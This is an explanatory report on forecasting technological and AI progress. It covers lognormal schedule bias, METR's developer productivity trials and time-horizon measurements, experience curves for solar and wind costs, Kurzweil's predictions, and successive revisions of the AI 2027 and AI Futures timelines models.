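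The IT estimates that Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected were typically "most likely" cases, with little added for contingencies. A plan made of such estimates will usually finish late even if each one is correct.

Imagine a goal that requires five steps, one after another. Each step has a median duration of one year, and the durations follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long right-hand tail. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8, so a step has roughly a two-in-three chance of taking between five months and two years and three months. For a lognormal distribution with median m and log standard deviation σ:

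likeliest duration (the mode) = m × e^(−σ²)

average duration = m × e^(σ²/2)

With these numbers the likeliest duration of a step is 0.53 years and the average is 1.38 years.

| Method | Total |
|---|---|
| Add the likeliest duration of each step | 2.6 years |
| Add the median duration of each step | 5 years |
| Take the median of the total | about 6.3 years |
| Add the average duration of each step | 6.9 years |

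A planner who assumes each step will take its most likely time will estimate 2.6 years for the project. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing by then is only about 1%, because all five would have to go quickly. Adding the median times instead gives a date that the project has only a little more than a one-in-four chance of meeting, because slow steps add more time than fast ones save. The most likely total is a little over five years, about twice the planner's estimate.

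The size of the gap depends on how much the steps' durations vary together. If one cause, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed all of them equally, the total would behave like a single step five times as long, with a median of five years and a most likely value of 2.6 years. The planner would then be right about the most likely date, but the project would probably still miss it.

This problem affects any detailed scenario, such as *AI 2027*, written by repeatedly asking what will most probably happen next. The resulting dates can be too early even if the writer doesn't want early dates and judges every step correctly. The remedy is to put a probability distribution on the length of each step and combine the distributions, usually by simulation. Increasing each estimate by a fixed percentage would not give the same result, because the size of the error depends on the number of steps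 and how uncertain each one is.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Forecasts of AI research often assume that AI tools will speed up the people who build the next AI. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested how well software developers can judge such a speed-up. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

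| Who estimated, or what METR measured | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers were slower with AI, but after months of using it they still believed they had been faster. If a manager had scheduled the work using the developers' forecast, it would have taken 57% longer than planned, even with perfect estimates of the time needed without AI. The developers were much better at judging which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their predicted and actual times. Buehler's thesis students similarly ranked the work well but misjudged how long it would take.

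Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large and complex, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The models in the trial are now well out of date, so the trial is mainly useful as evidence about developers' self-assessment.

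METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why its results were unreliable. The trial had data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so both intervals include zero effect.

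The second trial probably understated the benefit, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

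METR next gave everyone the same task to avoid the problem of selected tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on a single task, so it can't show how much faster either model makes people than working without AI.

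Self-reports are much easier to collect. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers gave median estimates that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR is sceptical that the gains are this large. Some models that forecast when AI milestones will arrive use self-reported speed-ups as an input, and an error like the one the developers made in 2025 would make the forecast dates too early.

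## How well has extending a trend predicted technology outside AI?

A forecaster can extend a trend using only a measured series and the assumption that it will keep moving at its past rate, without anyone's estimate of how long the work will take. Companies and statisticians have recorded the costs of many products for decades, so researchers can check how often that assumption held. It mostly held for costs, and in energy the resulting forecasts beat those of experts. But the range of plausible outcomes becomes very wide when forecasters extend a short record far ahead, and some trends changed pace while investment was still strong.

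### Two rules for falling costs

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls at a steady rate over time:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−μt)

Here μ is the yearly rate of decline. At μ = 0.10, the cost halves about every seven years.

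Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying how aeroplanes got cheaper to build. In Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Every doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by the same percentage. If w is 0.32, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper.

Moore's law implies that progress continues whatever anyone does, while Wright's law implies that it slows when production slows. But if cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, the two give the same forecast, because Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = w × g. With w at 0.32 and production doubling every 2.2 years, the cost falls at the 10% rate above.

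In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both rules by hindcasting. For a given past date, they fitted each rule only to earlier data and compared its forecasts with what happened next. They used records of 10 to 39 years for 62 technologies, ranging from beer to transistors. They also tested four other rules, including one that used annual production and two that combined several causes of progress.

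Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The most elaborate rule, which combined the two, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between rules.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products. Production usually grows so smoothly that the data can't show whether Moore's law or Wright's law is right, but the difference will matter once growth slows. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so deployment has to slow before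 then. Moore's law puts solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, and Wright's law puts it at $12 to $15. Anyone extending a series that depends on rapidly growing spending faces the same choice between the two laws, and Moore's law, which extends the trend by date, will give the more optimistic forecast if spending growth slows.

### How far ahead a record can reach

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of such a forecast should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so nothing pulls the cost back to its old line after a bad year. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Its forecast errors follow a simple formula:

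variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The τ term in the bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the slope, which causes larger errors the further the line extends. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back, and beyond that the slope term is larger.

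Solar panels show how quickly the range widens. Their price fell about 10% a year with K at 0.15, so a 15-year forecast puts the price at 22% of today's. The table gives the 95% range around that forecast for a 33-year record, the length Farmer and Lafond had, and for a five-year record. The last column uses their refined formula, which allows for good and bad years coming in runs.

| Length of record | τ + τ²/m | Price in 15 years, simple formula | Price in 15 years, allowing for runs |
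|---|---|---|---|
| 33 years | 21.8 | 6% to 88% of today's | 3% to 143% |
| 5 years | 60 | 2% to 218% of today's | 1% to 437% |

A forecaster with only five years of data can't rule out that solar panels will cost several times more in 15 years. With 33 years of data, a large fall in cost is very likely, though its size is still uncertain.

Dividing the error by the yearly rate of progress converts it into time. Under the simple formula, the date at which solar reaches a given price has a standard error of about seven years with the long record and nearly 12 with the short one. Faster technologies reach their milestones sooner, but their shocks are also larger, roughly in proportion to their speed. For a series that improves at a rate of 0.5 a year, extending a five-year record three years ahead still gives a standard error of about 21 months. Measures of AI ability, such as time horizons,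 have short, steep records like this.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 hindcasts, each made from six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with distance much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size, so they added the allowance for runs. Longer records gave smaller errors, so discarding old data didn't help. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of their series were long enough to test this.

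Their sample is biased in the method's favor because they removed 13 of the original 66 technologies for showing no significant improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose costs rose about 13% a year. They judged improvement on each technology's whole record, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have seen. Long cost records are also more likely to exist for products that succeeded. The results therefore show how well trends continue in technologies that keep improving, but not whether a new technology will improve.

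A smooth trend over decades can also hide uneven progress from year to year. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tracked the best specifications available in 1.74 million records of electronic components. In a detailed study of 29 capabilities, 78% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. Like Nagy and colleagues, they found that a more complicated model predicted no better than a simple one. Across 204 capabilities, adding data on manufacturers and competing products did not improve predictions of advances based on the history of the best specifications alone.

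### Experts and official forecasts of energy costs

Researchers have compared trend forecasts with expert judgment most directly in energy. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) studied six technologies whose costs experts had forecast as probability ranges. They generated forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws, using only data available at the time, and compared both sets of forecasts with costs in 2019.

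The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But the median forecasts from both the models and the experts were too high for five of the six, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the work. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market changes across the energy sector sped up progress in all these technologies together. If so, the five overestimates are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The comparison also covers ten years at most.

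Wind experts also underestimated how far costs would fall. A panel made forecasts in 2015, and within five years costs had fallen much further than it expected. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that when researchers repeated the survey, the new panel's forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower than the old panel's. But experts have been too optimistic about other technologies. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. The direction of experts' errors on one technology is therefore a poor guide to the direction of their errors on another.

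Official forecasts of solar power have also been too low. In the mid-2010s, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, had a scenario with an unusually high share of renewables in which solar supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar's share passed 8% in 2025 after output more than doubled in three years, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). At that pace it would reach 16% around 2030.

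Extending the growth of solar power gave a worse forecast. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if growth continued at its past rate, solar would supply 20% of all energy by 2027. Electricity is only about a fifth of energy use, so solar's actual share of the total in 2025 was roughly 2%. They had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. Production growth must eventually slow as solar takes up more of the market, while the cost of a panel can fall for decades.

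The IEA still expects slower growth than the recent trend implies. In October 2025 it cut its forecast of solar growth to 2030 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). According to pv magazine, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* projects that the world will add an average of 540 gigawatts of solar a year to 2035. The world added 605 gigawatts in 2025. One year can't refute a ten-year average, but for the forecast to hold, annual additions must now fall below their 2025 level.

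Baumgärtner and Farmer found an easily fixed cause of such errors in about 570 scenarios from 13 models that climate researchers use. For solar, 85% of the scenarios had costs above the pair's own median forecast, and several assumed less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. Many of the scenarios started from an outdated solar cost. After the pair corrected the starting figures, most scenarios agreed well with the median forecast. A forecaster who gets the slope of a trend right can still predict a change years too late if the latest data point is old.

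### Trends that bent

Wind power shows that the fall in a technology's total cost can slow even if each part of the cost keeps changing at the same rate. The price of turbines fell by about 4% a year from 1980, but the cost of installing them and connecting them to the grid hasn't fallen in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, these costs make up more of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar has no such floor yet, because panel and installation costs have both fallen by 12% a year.

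This kind of bend is hard to see coming. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $80 falls at a rate of 12% a year and $20 never changes. After ten years it costs $44. A forecaster who assumes the total will keep falling at its average rate over those ten years will predict about $19 after another ten, which is less than the fixed part alone. The real figure will be about $27. In the early years the falling part is so large that the total seems to be falling exponentially.

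Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of building coal plants fell until about 1980 and then began to rise, while the price of coal itself has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Fuel is about 40% of the cost of coal electricity, which limits how much even far cheaper plants could reduce the total. Trends can also end because the product changes. The cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law closely until Ford moved on to better and more expensive cars, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

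The best-known break in a computing trend is in processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second. Intel's desktop processors went from about 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and another decade at that rate would have taken them past 100 gigahertz. Instead they levelled off near 4 gigahertz, because engineers could no longer lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, and faster chips would have overheated. Chip makers kept adding transistors, so Moore's original trend continued, and they used the extra transistors to build several processors into each chip. Total computing power per chip kept rising each year, but programs that couldn't split their work between processors gained much less.

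Progress can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of the cost of reaching orbit, found that launch costs follow Wright's law very closely, but that progress became faster around 2010. Someone who extended the trend in 2009 would therefore have been too pessimistic. The study's central forecast is that the cost per kilogram will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040 if payloads keep growing at their recent rate.

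### Kurzweil's dated predictions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the most famous attempt to predict dates for particular products from computing trends. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying the pace of change because technology businesses so often fail through bad timing. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the book as one of its five cases.

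Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to score Kurzweil's predictions. They judged the predictions for 2009 to be about evenly split between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good over ten years. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), he reported that 34 volunteers had assessed 105 predictions for 2019 and rated more than half of them strongly wrong.

Kurzweil rated his own predictions much more highly, partly because of differences in scoring. A commenter on *assessing kurzweil the results*, Armstrong's earlier post about the 2009 predictions, pointed out that Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently. Readers may also disagree about whether a claim that people do something means everybody, most people or at least one person. But loose wording can't explain why the 2019 predictions did so much worse than the 2009 ones, since Kurzweil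 wrote both sets in the same style.

Computing kept improving exponentially, but more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He predicted that by 2019 a machine costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. A high-end Apple desktop fell short by a factor of about 1,000, according to the blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019). That comparison is a little harsh because graphics cards offered much more computing for the money, but they also fell short by a factor of 100 or more. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a factor of 1,000 is ten years of progress and a factor of 100 is nearly seven.

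Many of his predictions about products missed by more than his predictions about computing. He expected computers to disappear into walls, furniture, clothing and jewellery by 2019. Cheap chips made that possible, but somebody also had to design the products, find a use for them and persuade people to buy them, and none of this gets twice as easy every year or two. Other forecasters have had the same trouble. *Futurist predictions* scores well-known futurists and gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for accuracy, noting that he relied partly on exponential progress in computers and biotechnology. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review*'s picks of breakthrough technologies forecast poorly, and contrasts them with chips, which improved rapidly for decades.

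### When trends hold

Three conditions might explain these results. A trend should be safest to extend when many independent groups contribute to it, investment is steady, and the series directly measures the quantity of interest. Solar panels meet all three. They had become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2005, before Chinese manufacturers entered world markets, and have become about ten times cheaper since, so no single country's industry accounts for the trend. Baumgärtner and Farmer also found that when one country's installation costs differ from the world average, the gap mostly closes within five to seven years, probably because countries learn from each other.

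The other cases fit less well. The table is a rough judgment of how each one scores.

| Series | Many contributors | Steady investment | Measured directly | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trend held |
| Wind electricity cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trend is flattening |
| Processor clock speed | Few | Yes | Yes | Trend stopped |
| Nuclear electricity cost | Few | No | Yes | Cost rose |
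| Cost of reaching orbit | Few | No | Yes | Trend sped up |
| Kurzweil's 2019 products | Yes | Mixed | No | Mostly late or wrong |

Whether a trend directly measures the thing being predicted explains Kurzweil's record well, because he extended a trend in computing to date products that depended on much else. The number of contributors explains less, since SpaceX alone now launches most of the world's payload and launch costs have still followed Wright's law. Wind power and processor clock speed are the hardest cases to explain, because both had strong investment and direct measurements, yet neither trend held. A large part of the cost of wind power had never been falling, and one physical limit blocked further gains in clock speed.

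How standardised a technology is may be a better predictor. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* says that experts' ratings of how complex a design is, and how much it must be adapted to each site, work better than their forecasts of future costs. It describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who matched such ratings to the usual rates of cost decline for that type of technology. Their projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100% for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The link with standardisation also fits the record of solar farms, which repeat the same work thousands of times and rarely run far over budget, and of wind, where each generation of turbines is bigger and harder to install than the last.

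These ratings apply to components, so a forecaster can look for the part of a system that isn't improving before that part dominates the total. The same check is possible in AI research. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. That work would be the equivalent of installation in wind power. Extending trends only for the tasks that AI already speeds up would give too early a date.

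## How do trend models date AI milestones?

Extending a trend in AI ability requires a measure that can score both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2026. Most tests can't do this, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly and researchers have to write a harder test. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by rating each task by how long it takes a skilled human. The best-known trend models of AI started from this measure, but they also required an assumption about the time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated programmer.

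### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It hires software engineers, machine learning specialists and security experts to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (h / H)^k)

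Here h is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the AI's time horizon and k sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When h equals H, that chance is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the shorter task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works alone, which is usually several times shorter. The AI's success rate also varies among two-hour tasks, so it doesn't succeed on half its attempts at each one. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

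The human completion times are probably too long, because the testers, who average about five years' experience, start each task without the background an employee would have. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because each has complete instructions and a result a computer can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work.

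In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which it rounds to seven months. The doubling time was 131 days for models from 2023 onwards and 89 days for models from 2024 onwards. These figures depend on which tasks METR includes. When it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Those changes made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models.

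The measurement is weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If an AI completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

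METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so a trend measured on tasks that a computer can score may predict progress on only part of the work a Superhuman AI Researcher must do.

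### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, a forecaster can date any target with one formula:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Going from a 16-hour time horizon to a 167-hour one, which is about a month of full-time work, takes log₂(167 / 16), or about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months and about 24 months if it doubles every seven. If the best model had a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, AI would complete half of month-long tasks by the summer of 2027 at the faster rate and by the spring of 2028 at the slower one.

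| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Time at four months each | Time at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |

The choice of doubling time affects the forecast date more than errors in the starting point do. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 spans about two doublings, or eight months at the faster rate. Evidence from other technologies favours the slower doubling time. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, so discarding the data from before 2024 would be a mistake if AI behaved like the products they studied. However, models released after METR's January estimate continued the fast trend.

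The doubling time may also keep shrinking. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. A horizon of three work years would then be 24 months away, instead of 34 with a constant doubling time. The shrinking intervals add up to ten times the first one, so the horizon would become infinite after 40 months and any finite target would be reached before then. For long enough targets, the date therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of curve rather than the choice of target.

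### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with its own timelines model, which estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This meant an AI that could do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. The milestone was a forerunner of the Automated Coder and somewhat stricter.

They estimated the date in two ways. In the first, they extended the time-horizon trend until it reached a level they judged sufficient. In the second, they predicted when AI would reach the top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also uses for its time horizons. They then listed what an AI with those scores would still lack, such as the ability to handle very large codebases or to work without outside feedback, and estimated how long each gap would take to close.

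The second half of that method is a plan-based forecast. The forecasters estimated a range of times for closing each gap and simulated the total time, which avoids the mistake of adding up the most likely durations. But nobody had measured how fast the gaps were closing, and their list could be missing some. They added an entry for difficulties they hadn't thought of, much as a builder adds a contingency.

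In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecast. One objection, which the forecasters accepted, was that many different curves fit the past time horizons equally well and lead to very different dates. Titotal also thought they had given too much weight, 45%, to horizons growing faster than exponentially. They replied that they should have given that possibility more weight, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must eventually bend upwards. They also expected later doublings to be easier, since going from 1,000 years to 2,000 requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to two.

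The argument about infinite horizons is sound as far as it goes, but it can't be used to date when the trend begins to bend upward from an exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The shorter doubling times since 2024 could be the start of the bend or a one-time increase in the growth rate.

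Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it didn't reproduce past time horizons or plausible past speed-ups of AI research. The forecasters traced most of this to a bug in their code. With the bug fixed, the faster-than-exponential version matched the past well, though they admitted this was luck because they hadn't checked it before publishing. The fix made the exponential version match the past less well.

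Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, pointed out, and a few smaller ones, moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 under the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters rejected titotal's broader claim that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little empirical support. They argued that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

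The corrections moved the date by 27 months, longer than it would take to reach month-long tasks at the slower doubling rate. By late 2026, new evidence had led the forecasters to expect dates close to the original one again, but that doesn't make the original calculation right.

### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI speeds up its own development. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Increasing effective compute produces more capable AI, which writes code and later helps choose experiments. This improves the software and raises effective compute further. The supply of computing power for experiments limits how fast this loop runs.

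The forecaster must also decide how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. The team at first set this by extending the time-horizon trend to the horizon each forecaster thought the Automated Coder would require. Their dates moved later, largely because the new model assumed a smaller speedup from partly automated research than the April 2025 model did.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
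|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, late 2029 | Automated Coder, early 2032 | Smaller gains from partial automation |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, mid-2028 | Automated Coder, mid-2030 | Faster time-horizon growth |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, November 2027 | Automated Coder, January 2030 | New measures alongside time horizons |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher, 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

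In the April revision, described in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four after METR's new task set and three new models pointed to faster growth. He also cut the 80% horizon needed for the Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a plain extrapolation over eight doublings, the shorter doubling time would bring the date forward by about a year, and the lower target by another six months. Together these roughly match the actual change, so perhaps a third of it came from his impression of Opus 4.6. The team also had evidence pointing the other way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

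By August Lifland and colleagues preferred the AI speed-up of coding to both time horizons and company revenue. They were less unsure what speed-up would correspond to the Automated Coder than what time horizon would. Their simple version uses almost the same formula as before:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))

The calculation subtracts one from each speed-up because a speed-up of one means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

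The present speed-up is hard to estimate. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's second trial with software developers, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while an Anthropic staff survey in April averaged 4. With his other two estimates unchanged, a speed-up of 1.04 moves the date to April 2030 and a speed-up of 4 moves it to September 2027. He adjusted for staff probably overestimating their own speed-up, as METR's developers had in 2025. But he noted that a constant bias would hardly affect the doubling time, because inflated estimates can still grow at the true rate.

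All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The forecasters still disagreed widely about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo was 90% sure of one by April 2030, Brendan Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Their 10% dates all fell between January and June 2027. These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

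### METR's report on Anthropic

Three months later, METR published a report that none of these forecasts had anticipated. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

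The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent gain. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do.

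METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check all the evidence for METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

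Five days later Lifland and colleagues published new dates. They calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. A twofold acceleration, 80% of it due to AI, gives about that figure if the shares multiply, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation gives only 1.3 for the 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress depends on computing power as well as labour.

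They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the level of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
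| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on self-reports or on data from Anthropic. Davidson's model also assumes that AI progress can keep accelerating through better software alone. Three of the extrapolations ignore any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late, while exaggerated self-reports would make some dates too early.

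In the last method, the team ran the AI Futures Model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one run in 25 had gone that fast, so the February date comes from settings that the team had considered unlikely. Filtering the runs won't fix the model if it is wrong in some other way. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. The team looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but came to no strong conclusions.

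They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a slowdown in September, while METR was still working at Anthropic.

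### Measured and judged inputs

Most of these models combine a measured series with numbers that somebody had to judge.

| Input | How forecasters obtain it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI's success rate on METR's tasks | Measured | Reliable for horizons up to about 16 hours |
| Human time for tasks of eight hours or more | Mostly estimated | People timed on 5 of 31 tasks |
| Doubling time of the horizon | Fitted to data, but the forecaster chooses the starting year | 89 to 196 days |
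| Horizon needed for the Automated Coder | Judged | One year, previously three (Kokotajlo) |
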